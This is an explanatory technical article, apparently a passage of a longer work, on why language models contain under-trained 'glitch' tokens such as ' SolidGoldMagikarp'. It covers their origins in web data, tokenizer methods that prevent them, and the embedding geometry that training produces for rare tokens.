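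*Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) describes the training of a 120-billion-parameter model for Indian languages and code. A count over the whole training corpus showed that many of the model's 131,072 vocabulary entries never occurred. Some were digits of Indian scripts, which were absent because the texts used the digits 0 to 9 even in passages written in those scripts. The rest were tokens with tabs and Windows line endings, which earlier clean-up had removed from the code.

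### Where the strings came from

People who searched the web for GPT-2's glitch tokens found likely origins for most of them. " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and " Smartstocks" are the Reddit usernames of some of the most active members of a forum for counting upwards, one number at a time. " davidjl" is the beginning of another counter's username, "davidjl123". "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", "quickShip" and "catentry" appear in the code of an online shop's product page. At least ten tokens come from the space-flight game Kerbal Space Program, and others come from Minecraft logs.

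Another group, including " Leilan", " Dragonbound" and " Mechdragon", comes from the Japanese mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. "サーティワン", Japanese for "thirty-one", seems to come from the game too. The ice-cream chain Baskin-Robbins, known for its 31 flavours, once sponsored a dungeon in the game, and seven of the names in it began with this word.

Such searches show where a string appears, but not which pages OpenAI used. Still, many of the origins are counting threads, shop pages and game logs, which repeat the same strings many times. BPE turns frequently repeated strings into tokens, even when the repetition comes from only a few places.

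Even a token that occurs often may get little useful training. GPT-2's vocabulary has tokens for runs of the characters "ÃÂ", which probably come from text decoded with the wrong character encoding. The runs are 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 characters long, because BPE kept merging each run with a copy of itself. In OpenWebText, the 64-character token occurs 9,468 times, far more often than " practition". But all of these occurrences are on pages from archive.org, and one page contains about 200,000 such characters in a row. From such a page, a model mostly learns that the token follows itself. When Rumbelow and Watkins asked GPT-3's davinci-instruct-beta to repeat runs of up to 32 characters, it failed every time.

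The same kind of repetition probably explains the advertising strings in GPT-4o's vocabulary. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), six experts examined the more than 1,600 tokens that have more than two Chinese characters. They classed 773 (46.6%) as polluted, which mostly means that they come from spam. Of these, 459 refer to online gambling and 219 to pornography. One polluted token is "天天中彩票", roughly "win the lottery every day". A classifier trained on the experts' labels found far lower shares in other vocabularies, including 1.7% in BLOOM, 1.0% in Qwen and 0.2% in DeepSeek-V3.

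In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly repeated 96.0% of normal Chinese tokens but only 54.2% of the polluted ones. GPT-4 Turbo has an older vocabulary that lacks these tokens, so it splits the same strings into smaller pieces. It repeated all of them correctly, so GPT-4o's difficulty seems to come from the single tokens that represent the strings rather than from the strings themselves.

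The polluted tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary may not be rare in the way that " SolidGoldMagikarp" is. When given one polluted token, GPT-4o often answered with others, as if it had learned to associate them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these tokens appeared in the first stage of training, which uses large amounts of web text, but not in the later stages, which train the model to answer requests. On one Chinese news page from the public collection mC4, they found one polluted token 67 times, in blocks of spam above and below ordinary text. This fits their explanation, which remains a conjecture because OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training data.

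### Preventing such tokens

The check that needs the least computation is to convert each token to text and back, which reveals unreachable tokens before any training. Land and Bartolo used this check to find that the tokenizers of Gemma and Yi split up tokens that their developers had added for web-page tags, and Google's team released a fix. The check cannot find tokens that are reachable but rare. For these, Land and Bartolo recommend building the tokenizer from text that represents the model's training data, processing text the same way at every stage, and looking for under-trained tokens after a small trial run.

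Before training a model, developers can also count how often each token occurs. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) describes such a count for a shortened version of GPT-4o's vocabulary. In a test corpus of about 1 billion tokens, 2,083 of the 131,072 entries never occurred and another 289 occurred at most 1,000 times. The developers removed all 2,372. Shravan used this tokenizer for the model described above, and a new count still showed many unused tokens, so one count is evidently not enough if the training text later changes.

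Shravan then changed the training text instead of the vocabulary. He replaced about 4.7 million ordinary digits next to Indian scripts with native ones, and added code from sources where tabs and Windows line endings are normal. This gave the unused tokens training examples, although the writers of those texts had used ordinary digits. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) argues that frequency counts and embedding checks should be standard in evaluating a tokenizer.

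Other measures change how BPE chooses its merges. Chizhov and colleagues propose *Source-Attributed BPE*, which prefers pairs that occur in many places. Its best-performing version gives each pair the score

*F* × log *R* × *L*

where *F* is the number of times the pair occurs, *R* the number of code projects that contain it and *L* the number of programming languages. Suppose that one pair occurs 1,000 times in a single project, while another occurs 200 times across 50 projects and four languages. Ordinary BPE merges the first pair first. Under the new rule the first pair scores 0, because the logarithm of 1 is 0, and the second scores 200 × 3.91 × 4, or about 3,130.

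*BPE Gets Picky* (2024) instead introduces Picky BPE, which removes fragments while it is still building the vocabulary. After each merge, Picky BPE divides the number of times a token occurred in the merged pair by the number of times it occurred in total. If the result reaches a threshold such as 0.9, it deletes the token. In the toy vocabulary with "quiz", "quit" and "quay", the token "qui" occurs eight times before the merge that creates "quiz", and five of these are in "quiz". The ratio is 5/8, or about 0.63, so "qui" stays. The next merge creates "quit" and uses all three remaining occurrences, so the ratio is 3/3, or 1, and Picky BPE deletes "qui".

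The tokenizer can still build "quiz", because it stores the deletions along with the merges and replays both in order. A user who types "quip" now gets "qu", "i" and "p" instead of the unfamiliar "qui". The model also learns from text split this way. Deleting merge rules after training is riskier, as the "Infrastructure" example from *GlitchPatch* shows.

*BPE Gets Picky* reports that, in a joint English and German vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, a threshold of 0.9 removed 160 tokens and a threshold of 0.6 removed 805. Better tokens replaced them, so the same text needed up to 1% fewer tokens. The removed tokens mostly had the small embeddings typical of under-training. English–German translation scores stayed within the margin of error. The experiments did not include a large language model.

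Chizhov and colleagues later compared the two methods with ordinary BPE on computer code from projects that were not in the training text.

| Method | Bytes of code per token | Vocabulary entries used | Confirmed under-trained tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BPE | 3.62 | 29,240 | 640 of 646 |
| Picky BPE | 3.61 | 28,673 | not reported |
| Source-Attributed BPE | 3.64 | 31,567 | 44 of 646 |

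Picky BPE did not help here, perhaps because strings from single projects were a bigger problem than fragments. Source-Attributed BPE nearly eliminated such strings. The remaining under-trained tokens were mostly fragments of common words, such as "OOLEAN" from "BOOLEAN" and "trieve" from "retrieve". The two methods address different causes, and Chizhov and colleagues suggest combining them. Their models had only 100 million parameters and were trained on about 16 billion tokens, so a large model trained on far more text would probably have fewer under-trained tokens even without either method.

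A third option is to avoid BPE. The *Unigram* method starts with a very large vocabulary and repeatedly removes the entries that contribute least, so it doesn't need to keep the shorter pieces that BPE merges into a longer token. *MinGram* (2026) counts the entries in each vocabulary that occur at most 718 times in a corpus other than the one used to build it, and reports 172 for BPE and 24 for Unigram. The rarest BPE tokens included " practition" and "senal", the fragment of "arsenal" that had turned up in GPT-3's answers. A simplified version of Unigram introduced in the same paper had fewer than ten such entries. But Unigram can need more tokens for the same text, which makes a model slower and more expensive to run. In *BPE Gets Picky*, it needed 14% more tokens than BPE for English text.

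*MUTANT* (2025) uses BPE for the first 90% of the vocabulary and fills the rest with tokens that span several words. In 1-billion-parameter models trained on the same text, this vocabulary had far fewer tokens with embeddings close to those of deliberately unused tokens than an ordinary BPE vocabulary did. The last merges of ordinary BPE produce its rarest tokens, so replacing them with frequent phrases, such as greetings or set expressions, plausibly uses the space better. But the comparison used only embeddings, and a token that looks unused does not always glitch.

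## How does training give different tokens nearly the same vector?

A token that never occurs in the training text still has an input embedding and an output embedding. The model scores its whole vocabulary every time it predicts a token, so every output embedding changes at every step, but it uses an input embedding only when that token occurs in the text. As a result, the output embeddings of absent tokens drift in a common direction, while their input embeddings keep their random starting values or shrink towards zero. Models with tied embeddings use the same vector for input and output, so the drift affects both.

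### A push away from every answer

During training, the model predicts the next token of a real text and compares its prediction with the token that actually follows, the *target*. The *cross-entropy loss* measures the error as −log *p*ₜ, where *p*ₜ is the probability the model gave to the target *t*. Writing out the probability in terms of logits gives

loss = −logitₜ + log Σⱼ *e*^(logitⱼ)

A small increase in the logit of token *i* raises the second term by *p*ᵢ times that increase. If *i* is the target, the first term also falls by the full increase. Since the logit is *h* · *E*ᵢ, it changes with *E*ᵢ in proportion to *h*, and the gradient of the loss for this output embedding is

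gradientᵢ = (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ) *h*

where *y*ᵢ is 1 for the target and 0 for every other token. Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small number η, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the embedding.

In the toy example with *h* = (2, 1), the model gave " apples" a probability of 73% and " bones" 27%. If " apples" is the target and η is 0.1, its embedding moves towards *h* by 0.1 × 0.27 × (2, 1), or about (0.054, 0.027). The embedding of " bones" moves almost exactly as far in the opposite direction. The embedding of " of" also moves away from *h*, but only by about two millionths, because its probability was very low.

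A token that is never the target only gets pushes of −η*p*ᵢ*h*. Any two such tokens get pushes in the same direction at every step, and at first with nearly the same strength, since a new model gives each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens a probability of roughly 1 in 50,000. The pushes also cannot drive the two apart. For a small step, the squared distance between them changes by about

−2η (*p*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ) (*h* · *E*ᵢ − *h* · *E*ⱼ)

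The token with the higher logit also has the higher probability, so the two brackets have the same sign and the change is never positive. But the change is tiny because the probabilities are tiny, so the tokens barely approach each other either.

When training adds the same vector to two tokens' vectors, their cosine similarity can rise from about 0 to almost 1. For example, two random vectors of 768 numbers with a standard deviation of 0.02 each have a norm of about 0.55 and are nearly at right angles. If training adds the same vector of length 3 to both, their cosine similarity becomes about 0.97, but they remain 0.78 apart. For a given final hidden state *h*, the difference between their logits is also unchanged. If the numbers in *h* have a typical size of 1, this difference is typically about 0.8, enough to make one token twice as likely as the other. But the difference comes entirely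 from the random starting values, so it contains no information about which token fits the text.

How far the token vectors drift depends on how much many of the final vectors have in common, because pushes in opposite directions cancel and only the shared part adds up. Land and Bartolo suggest that the model learns such a constant component and uses it to give very negative logits to tokens that are never correct.

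A token that occurs now and then is also sometimes pulled in the other direction. Under plain gradient descent, one appearance as the target moves its embedding by almost η*h*, about as far as 50,000 pushes would when the model gives the token a probability of 1 in 50,000. This may partly explain why a few dozen occurrences seemed to be enough for " volunte" in GPT-2. However, developers rarely train language models with plain gradient descent, and the usual alternative increases the effect of the pushes.

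### Why the whole vocabulary shifts

In many models, the output embeddings of all tokens, including common ones, have moved away from the origin together. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) shows that the push on wrong answers does not fully explain this shift. Researchers once thought it did, because each prediction has one target and tens of thousands of wrong answers. But the probabilities add up to 1, and so do the *y*ᵢ, so the gradients of the whole vocabulary add up to zero. In the toy example, the pushes on " bones" and " of" exactly balance the pull on " apples". Under plain gradient descent, tokens that are never the target still drift, but the rest of the vocabulary moves the other way and the centroid stays where it was.

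This balance breaks down under Adam, the most widely used training method for language models. Adam keeps a running average of each gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that the average square is roughly proportional to how often a token occurs. If one token is 10,000 times rarer than another, Adam therefore enlarges its steps about 100 times as much as the other's. The enlarged pushes on rare tokens no longer cancel the pulls on common ones, so the centroid moves.

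To test this, they trained some models with *Coupled Adam*, which uses the same average squared gradient for every token in the vocabulary, and others with plain gradient descent plus momentum (SGD). The table shows the results for models with 125 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens.

| Method used for the embeddings | Distance of the centroid from the origin | Same distance as a share of the average norm | Test loss |
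|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 2.14 | 82% | 3.03 |
| Coupled Adam | 0.11 | 3% | 2.97 |
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | 2% | 3.00 |

When the centroid's distance from the origin is 82% of the average norm, the shift alone would give two unrelated tokens a cosine similarity of roughly 0.7 (0.82²). The shift also grows with training. With Adam, the centroid was 1.10 from the origin in models trained on 5 billion tokens. Coupled Adam did not remove the shift completely in larger models. In one with 2.6 billion parameters, the distance was 14% of the average norm, compared with 41% for Adam. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that tied embeddings cause the remaining shift, but they did not test this.

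An earlier paper, *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021), also points to rare tokens as the source. It reports that freezing their embeddings during training reduced the problem for the entire vocabulary. It traces the problem to the part of the gradient that pushes rare tokens away from the final vectors of more common targets. Adam enlarges these pushes the most.

The drift also slows less under Adam than under plain gradient descent, where a token's updates shrink as the model gives it a lower probability. Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so a steady gradient moves an embedding about as far when the probability is one in a million as when it is one in 50,000. This stops only when the gradients become so small that the constant Adam uses to prevent division by zero outweighs them.

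Adding the same vector *c* to every output embedding doesn't change the model's predictions, because it adds *h* · *c* to every logit and the probabilities depend only on differences between logits. In *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) use this to stabilize training by subtracting the centroid from every output embedding after each step, which leaves the loss unchanged.

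The shift matters because computers round large numbers more coarsely. Suppose one token has a logit of 128.5 and ten others have 128. The first should have a probability of 14.2%, but if its logit is rounded to 128, it gets 9.1%, the same as the others. Two tokens with slightly different output embeddings can thus get exactly the same logit, although their logits would have remained different if all logits had been smaller.

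### Input embeddings without updates

The input embedding of a token that never appears in the training data has zero gradient, because the model never looks up its row. Only weight decay can change the row. In its common form, weight decay multiplies each number by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, the factor is 0.99997. After 100,000 steps, each number in the row has shrunk to about 5% of its original value.

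The amount left depends on the learning rate schedule and the form of weight decay. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, for example, lowered it to 10% of its peak, though they did not apply weight decay to embeddings. With that schedule, about 19% would be left in the example instead of 5%. Stollenwerk and colleagues also describe a form of weight decay that does not depend on the learning rate and removes 0.01% at every step. Over 100,000 steps, it would leave 0.005%.

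Land and Bartolo found corresponding differences between real models. The first version of OLMo had no weight decay, so the rows of tokens absent from training kept their starting values. The rows of absent tokens are small but clearly non-zero in Pythia, which doesn't apply weight decay to them, and close to zero in OLMo v1.7, which does. A small norm is therefore a useful warning sign that a token may have been absent from training.

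Shrinking brings two rows closer together, but it does not make them point in the same direction. If two random rows shrink to 5%, the distance between them falls from 0.78 to 0.04, while their cosine similarity stays near 0. Most models then undo part of the shrinking, because each layer *normalizes* its input before using it. A common version, RMSNorm, divides a vector *x* by

√(mean of *x*² + ε)

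where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Without ε, the result would always have a root mean square (RMS) of 1, however short the original vector was. The next table continues the illustration, with an RMS of 0.02 at the start of training and ε = 0.00001. It leaves out the learned scaling factors that follow normalization, since they are the same for all tokens.

| Weight decay on an absent token over 100,000 steps | Share of the row left | RMS of the row | RMS after normalization |
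|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| λ = 0.1, learning rate falling to 10% | 19% | 0.004 | 0.77 |
| λ = 0.1, constant learning rate | 5% | 0.001 | 0.30 |
| 0.01% per step, whatever the learning rate | 0.005% | 0.0000009 | 0.0003 |

When an embedding row has shrunk to 5% of its original size, normalization makes the vector about 300 times longer, and the first layer gets clearly different inputs for two absent tokens. In the last row of the table, ε makes up most of the sum under the square root, so the two inputs are nearly the same. Whether the first layer gets similar inputs for two shrunken tokens therefore depends on settings unrelated to the tokens.

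Later layers have more difficulty distinguishing the two tokens because each layer adds its output to the unnormalized vector, not to the normalized copy. If the original vector is almost zero, the sum after the first layer is almost entirely that layer's output, some of which comes from other positions in the text. Later layers can then distinguish the tokens only if the first layer's output preserves the difference between them.

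In some models, even the first layer receives little of the difference between two shrunken rows. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's row before the first normalization. If the position vector had an RMS of 0.02 and two shrunken rows each had an RMS of 0.001, the two sums at the same position would have a cosine similarity of about 0.998, and normalization would mostly enlarge the part they share. GPT-2 has tied embeddings, so its rows do not simply shrink in this way, but the calculation applies to untied models that add position vectors. Many newer models instead encode positions inside the attention step, which leaves the token's row unchanged.

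A model can also fail on a token that is absent from its training data but has a quite distinct input embedding. In Pythia and the first OLMo, such a token has a random vector that differs from those of other absent tokens, but the layers were never trained on it. A wrong answer is therefore not evidence that the model has confused two tokens.

### One vector for both tasks

With tied embeddings, a token absent from the training data gets no gradient from the input side, but the output side updates its vector at every step. When someone types the token, the model looks up this vector, which may by then consist mostly of the drift it shares with other absent tokens. Weight decay shortens the vector, but further updates keep adding to it.

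Here normalization makes the tokens harder to distinguish. After the shift, the two vectors from the first illustration are about 3.05 long and 0.78 apart. Scaled to an RMS of 1, they are about 7 apart, compared with 39 for two random vectors without a shift and 12 for two that weight decay has reduced to 5%. If common tokens have the same shift, the first layer can learn to discount it, which leaves mainly the random starting values of the absent tokens.

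Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, provide evidence that the shared embeddings in tied models are generally shaped more by their output role than by their input role. They compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B. Separately trained models arrange their embeddings along different axes, so they fitted a linear map from one set of embeddings to the other and then measured the cosine similarity for each token. The tied embeddings' average similarity was 0.719 to the untied output embeddings and 0.525 to the untied input embeddings. Comparing GPT-Neo, which is tied, with Pythia, which is untied, gave 0.637 and 0.507. The models in each pair differ in more than tying (the two OLMo versions, for example, had different training data), but the results agree.

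Input embeddings also changed more slowly than output embeddings in the untied OLMo. After 20,000 steps, the input embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 to their starting values, compared with 0.56 for the output embeddings. When Lopardo and colleagues trained a tied OLMo-1B and recorded both gradients, the output side contributed about 70% of the total over the first 1,000 steps. That figure is for the whole embedding matrix, whereas a token that never occurs in the training data gets all of its gradient from the output side.

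To test whether this imbalance shapes the embeddings, they trained another tied model with the input gradients multiplied by 5. After 10,000 steps, its similarity to the untied input embeddings was 0.222 instead of 0.216, and its similarity to the output embeddings was 0.369 instead of 0.384. Both changes are in the expected direction, but small and from a single run of each model. Multiplying the input gradients also could not directly help an absent token, because its input gradient is zero.

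## Where do glitch tokens lie among the other embeddings?

The position of glitch tokens among the other embeddings varies between models. Rumbelow and Watkins first reported that many of GPT-J's glitch tokens are close to the centroid, the average of all embeddings. In the largest GPT-2, they are among the tokens farthest from the centroid, while in the smallest, some are among the closest and others among the farthest. Readers of the posts suggested that a model using greedy decoding can never choose glitch tokens because other tokens completely surround them. The mathematics is sound, but GPT-2 does not appear to have any tokens surrounded in this way.

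### Three models, three patterns

Rumbelow and Watkins measured each token's distance from the centroid in three models. The table leaves out control characters and single bytes, many of which are at nearly the same distance from the centroid as the glitch tokens.

| Model | Average distance | Some of the closest tokens | Some of the farthest tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 3.39 | " externalToEVA" (1.53), "quickShip" (1.53), " TheNitrome" (1.54) | "SPONSORED" (5.57), "soDeliveryDate" (5.41), "enegger" (5.41) |
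| GPT2-xl | 1.84 | "'re" (1.10), " It" (1.11), " That" (1.13) | "rawdownload" (3.34), "embedreportprint" (3.33), " TheNitrome" (3.32) |
| GPT-J | 1.00 | " attRot" (0.06), "EStreamFrame" (0.06), " SolidGoldMagikarp" (0.06) | "gif" (1.23), "kids" (1.20), "journal" (1.19) |

The original claim that glitch tokens lie near the centroid of the embeddings fits GPT-J best. The 50 tokens closest to its centroid are all glitch tokens or single bytes, and the first 28 are only 0.062 to 0.064 away, about 6% of the average distance. In GPT2-xl, the tokens near the centroid are instead some of the most common in English.

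In GPT2-small, the 20 farthest tokens include four glitch tokens: "soDeliveryDate", "inventoryQuantity", "natureconservancy" and "isSpecialOrderable". They also include word endings such as "theless" and "terday", which nearly always follow the same few beginnings. Perhaps a token moves outwards when the text before it makes it almost certain. A string that occurs only in one fixed piece of web page code could be similarly predictable.

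Other glitch tokens lie at ordinary distances from the centroid in some models. " gmaxwell" is 3.26 from the centroid in GPT2-small, close to the average. " petertodd" is the 74th closest token to the centroid in GPT-J but has an ordinary distance in both GPT-2 models.

Distances from the centroid in GPT2-small suggest that the 21 tokens closest to it are clumped together. Their distances differ by less than 0.007, whereas those of independent random positions in 768 dimensions would typically vary by about 0.04. This isn't proof, because two tokens can be equally far from the centroid and still be far apart, but Rumbelow and Watkins also noticed that the strange tokens tended to gather in a few clusters. Untrained tokens in models with tied embeddings share a drift that would produce such a clump.

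GPT2-xl repeated about half of the glitch tokens and the other two models only a fifth, so Rumbelow and Watkins wondered whether being close to the centroid makes a token harder to repeat. Three models are too few to tell. A commenter pointed out that GPT-J also has untied embeddings, unlike both GPT-2 models, and that this could itself make rare tokens harder to repeat.

### Input or output, distance or angle

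These figures are all straight-line distances. The GPT-2 models use the same matrix for input and output embeddings, so the figures apply to both. For GPT-J, they evidently describe only the input embeddings, because they match the distances in Watkins's *Mapping the semantic void* (2023), which have an average of 1.003 and a minimum of 0.06. Watkins changed rows of the GPT-J matrix to put new vectors into prompts, which works only with input embeddings.

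GPT-J's glitch tokens are also close to the centroid in angle. The centroid is 1.718 from the origin, and the tokens have norms of about 2. These figures imply a cosine similarity to the centroid of about 0.87 for an ordinary token and at least 0.999 for " SolidGoldMagikarp".

In GPT-J, the glitch tokens lie close to a point at a distance of 1.718 from the origin. They would be scattered around the origin if they had kept their random starting values or shrunk from them through weight decay.

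The training code might have added the same learned vector to every row, which would explain these figures. Weight decay could then shrink the token-specific part of an absent token's row, leaving little besides the shared vector. If what remained of the token-specific parts was small, random and similar in size, that would also explain why 28 tokens are almost equally far from the centroid. This is a conjecture, which one could test by checking GPT-J's training code.

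### Why a surrounded token never wins

The *convex hull* of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. For points on a flat board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of the original points, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

Suppose a model has five tokens with output embeddings (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0.1, 0.1). The first four are the corners of a square, and the fifth is inside it. For a final vector *h* = (2, 1), the logits are 2, −2, 1, −1 and 0.3, so the first token has the highest logit.

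The fifth token cannot win for any other *h* either, because its embedding is a weighted average of three others:

(0.1, 0.1) = 0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (−1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1)

Since a logit is a dot product, the fifth token's logit is the same weighted average of the other logits. Here it is 0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × (−2) + 0.1 × 1 = 0.3. An average can't exceed its largest input, and it equals that input only if all the inputs are equal. For an interior token, that happens only when *h* is zero and all five tokens tie.

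In general, if *E*₀ = *a*₁*E*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*E*ₙ is an interior point, then

*h* · *E*₀ = *a*₁(*h* · *E*₁) + … + *a*ₙ(*h* · *E*ₙ) ≤ the largest *h* · *E*ᵢ

Changing the model's layers can't remove this limit, because the layers only determine *h*. Random sampling can still pick the token, but in the example its probability never rises above about 20%, while (1, 0) can get more than 99% if *h* is (10, 0).

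Some models add a *bias*, a fixed number for each token, to the logits. If the fifth token had a bias of 1 and the others had none, it would have the highest logit for *h* = (0.5, 0), at 1.05 against 0.5, but still not for *h* = (2, 1). With a bias, the token with the highest logit depends on the length of *h* as well as its direction.

The centroid is always inside the hull because it is the average of all the points. A token exactly at the centroid of the output embeddings could therefore never get the highest score. The token farthest from the centroid is always a corner of the hull, because an average of several points cannot be farther away than all of them. In GPT2-xl that token is "rawdownload", so some final vector would give it the highest score, although the layers may never produce that vector.

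### Three million random directions

One reader tested the idea on GPT-J. Computing the convex hull of 50,257 embeddings in 4,096 dimensions was not feasible, so the reader drew 3 million random vectors in place of the hidden state *h* and recorded which token had the highest logit for each. A token inside the hull can never have the highest logit. As a control, the reader repeated the test with 50,257 random embeddings.

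| | GPT-J's embeddings | Random embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest wins for a token | 0 | 16 |
| Most wins for a token | 1,760 | 146 |
| Tokens that never won | 510 | 0 |

If every token were equally likely to win, each would win about 60 times, so chance can't explain the 510 tokens that never won. They include " SolidGoldMagikarp" and 84 others from the list of 133 weird tokens, which is about 64% of the list, compared with 1% of the whole vocabulary. The other 48 weird tokens won at least once, so they are not interior points of this matrix.

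A token with no wins may still be a corner of the hull. For example, "quickShip" is 0.124 from GPT-J's centroid. Suppose for illustration that the ordinary tokens are scattered at random around the centroid at a distance of 1. If *h* has length 1 and points from the centroid towards "quickShip", that token's logit is 0.124 higher than the centroid's. The ordinary tokens' logits typically differ from the centroid's by only 1/√4096, or about 0.016, and the highest of 50,000 would be about 0.066 above it, so "quickShip" would win.

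For a random *h* of the same length, the logit of "quickShip" typically differs from the centroid's by only about 0.002. For "quickShip" to have the highest logit, that difference would have to be more than 30 times as large, which would practically never happen in 3 million attempts. The test therefore mostly shows again that these tokens are close to the centroid.

The experiment also seems to have used GPT-J's input embeddings, but the hull argument is about output embeddings, which are separate in this model. The ten most frequent winners included "gif" and "kids", which are also among the tokens farthest from the centroid of the input embeddings. Using the wrong matrix may be why 72 of the first 93 vocabulary entries, which are digits, letters and punctuation marks, also never won. GPT-J can presumably write most of them easily, since it copied all 100 nonsense strings of letters and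 digits in the earlier test.

### Tokens that can never win, in small and large models

Before anyone noticed " SolidGoldMagikarp", Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) proved in *Stolen Probability* that a word whose embedding lies inside the convex hull of the embeddings always has a lower probability than some word on the hull. In their example, "the United States of America", a model could never give "America" a high probability if it were an interior point, however obvious it was from the words before it.

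The researchers trained two kinds of small language model, AWD-LSTM and Mixture of Softmaxes (MoS), and divided each model's vocabulary into interior words and all others. For the last two columns, they found the highest probability each word received anywhere in the training text, then averaged the 500 highest of these values in each group.

| Model | Dimensions | Words classed as interior | Interior words | Other words |
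|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM | 50 | 6,155 | 0.004% | 44.3% |
| AWD-LSTM | 100 | 5,205 | 0.018% | 89.2% |
| AWD-LSTM | 200 | 2,064 | 0.113% | 99.0% |
| MoS | 50 | 4,631 | 0.4% | 76.5% |
| MoS | 100 | 4,371 | 8.6% | 92.9% |
| MoS | 200 | 2,009 | 40.0% | 97.3% |

Small norms do not fully explain why interior words have lower maximum probabilities than other words. In the 100-dimensional MoS model, interior words had norms between 1.4 and 2.6, and their highest probabilities averaged 1.4%. For other words with norms in the same range, the average was 4.1%.

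The counts of interior words are less certain than the theorem. Exact methods were too slow above about ten dimensions, so Demeter and colleagues used an approximation and chose its setting so that it classed at least 1,000 words as interior. They could check it only on the first ten dimensions of one model. In that check, nearly all the words it classed as interior were interior, but it missed about a third of the interior words. The 40% in the last row is suspiciously high, because an interior word can never reach 50% when another word always has a higher probability. Some of these words were probably not interior.

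Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, replaced the approximation with an exact answer. For each token, they start with a quick search:

1. Use the token's own output embedding as *h*.
2. If another token wins, reflect *h* across the boundary on which the two tokens tie, so that the token being tested now beats that rival.
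3. Repeat until the token wins or the search has taken 2,500 steps.

If the search fails, they use linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of inequalities. The token has to score higher than every other token, and each comparison gives one inequality for *h*. The method either finds an *h* that satisfies all of them or proves that none exists within a chosen range.

None of the seven language models tested, including GPT-2 and BERT, had a token that could never receive the highest score. A quick search confirmed this in fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports the same result for two more models tested with the same code.

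Grivas and colleagues also tested 143 translation models and found such tokens in 13 of them, all from one family of models with 512 dimensions and a bias. The affected tokens were rare, and most were single characters or garbled strings. Only two were recognizable word stems: "erecti" in a Bulgarian–English model and "Предварительны", most of a Russian word for "preliminary", in an English–Russian one.

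The number of dimensions largely explains the difference between the two studies. Among five points in a plane, there can easily be one that the others surround. With more dimensions, a point has more directions in which to stick out. For 10,000 random output embeddings, Grivas and colleagues no longer expected any interior tokens above about 30 dimensions, and GPT-2 has at least 768. Demeter and colleagues had also seen the effect weaken as they added dimensions, though they expected larger vocabularies to partly offset this.

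The hull argument therefore does not explain the glitch tokens of GPT-2. For each of them, some final vector would give the token the highest score, but the layers may never have learned to produce such a vector. Grivas and colleagues raise this possibility for tokens that their search finds only with difficulty. In three translation models that differed only in their random starting values, 3, 8 and 366 tokens needed the exact method, so chance alone can change how easy tokens are to reach. Answering the question for GPT-J would require applying the exact method to its output embeddings.

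### What "density" means in thousands of dimensions

The usual measure of density, points per unit of volume, is of little use for embeddings. In a flat disc, a quarter of the area lies within half the radius of the centre, but in a ball with 768 dimensions, only 1 part in 2⁷⁶⁸ of the volume does, or about 1 in 10²³¹. A random cloud of tokens is therefore almost empty in the middle, and nearly all of its points are about equally far from the centre.

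In *Mapping the semantic void*, Watkins found that most GPT-J token embeddings lie between 0.9 and 1.1 from the centroid and have norms close to 2. He first described them as lying in the intersection of two hollow shells, one around the centroid and the other around the origin. Commenters replied that any random cloud centred away from the origin would look like this, and the measurements are consistent with that explanation. In many dimensions, the vector from the centroid to a typical token is nearly at right angles to the centroid vector. Since the centroid's norm is 1.718 and a typical token is 1.003 from the centroid, the token's norm should be about √(1.718² + 1.003²), or 1.99.

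The centroid's large offset from the origin is harder to explain by random geometry, because random vectors around the origin would average to nearly zero. The offset gives two unrelated GPT-J tokens a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (1.718²/2²), even though they are about 1.4 apart, farther than either is from the centroid.

A token near the centroid is also unusually close to all other tokens. Its distance from every ordinary GPT-J token is about 1.0, while ordinary tokens are about 1.4 from one another unless they are related. Rumbelow and Watkins found many glitch tokens among those with the smallest cosine distance to " newcom", "senal" and "slaught", and briefly thought they had discovered a connection, but then got similar lists for almost any token. A commenter identified this as *hubness*, the tendency of a few points in a high-dimensional space to be among the nearest neighbours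 of very many others.

Nearest neighbours in embedding space may have little to do with meaning. In *Sam Marks's Shortform*, Marks drew random vectors in GPT-2-large's embedding space and listed the ten tokens closest in direction to each. One list contained "Shelter", "Pil", "wired" and "Kor", while another was mostly related verbs such as "determines", "distinguishes" and "emphasizes".

Watkins also inserted vectors that belong to no token into the prompt "A typical definition of '…' is" and had GPT-J complete it. At the centroid, the model gave "a person who is not a member of a group". At a distance of about 1 from the centroid, where most real tokens lie, random vectors still mainly produced definitions about people in groups. The definitions varied most at distances between 5 and 10, where their subjects included small round objects, animals and royal families. Beyond about 500, definitions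 about groups reappeared.

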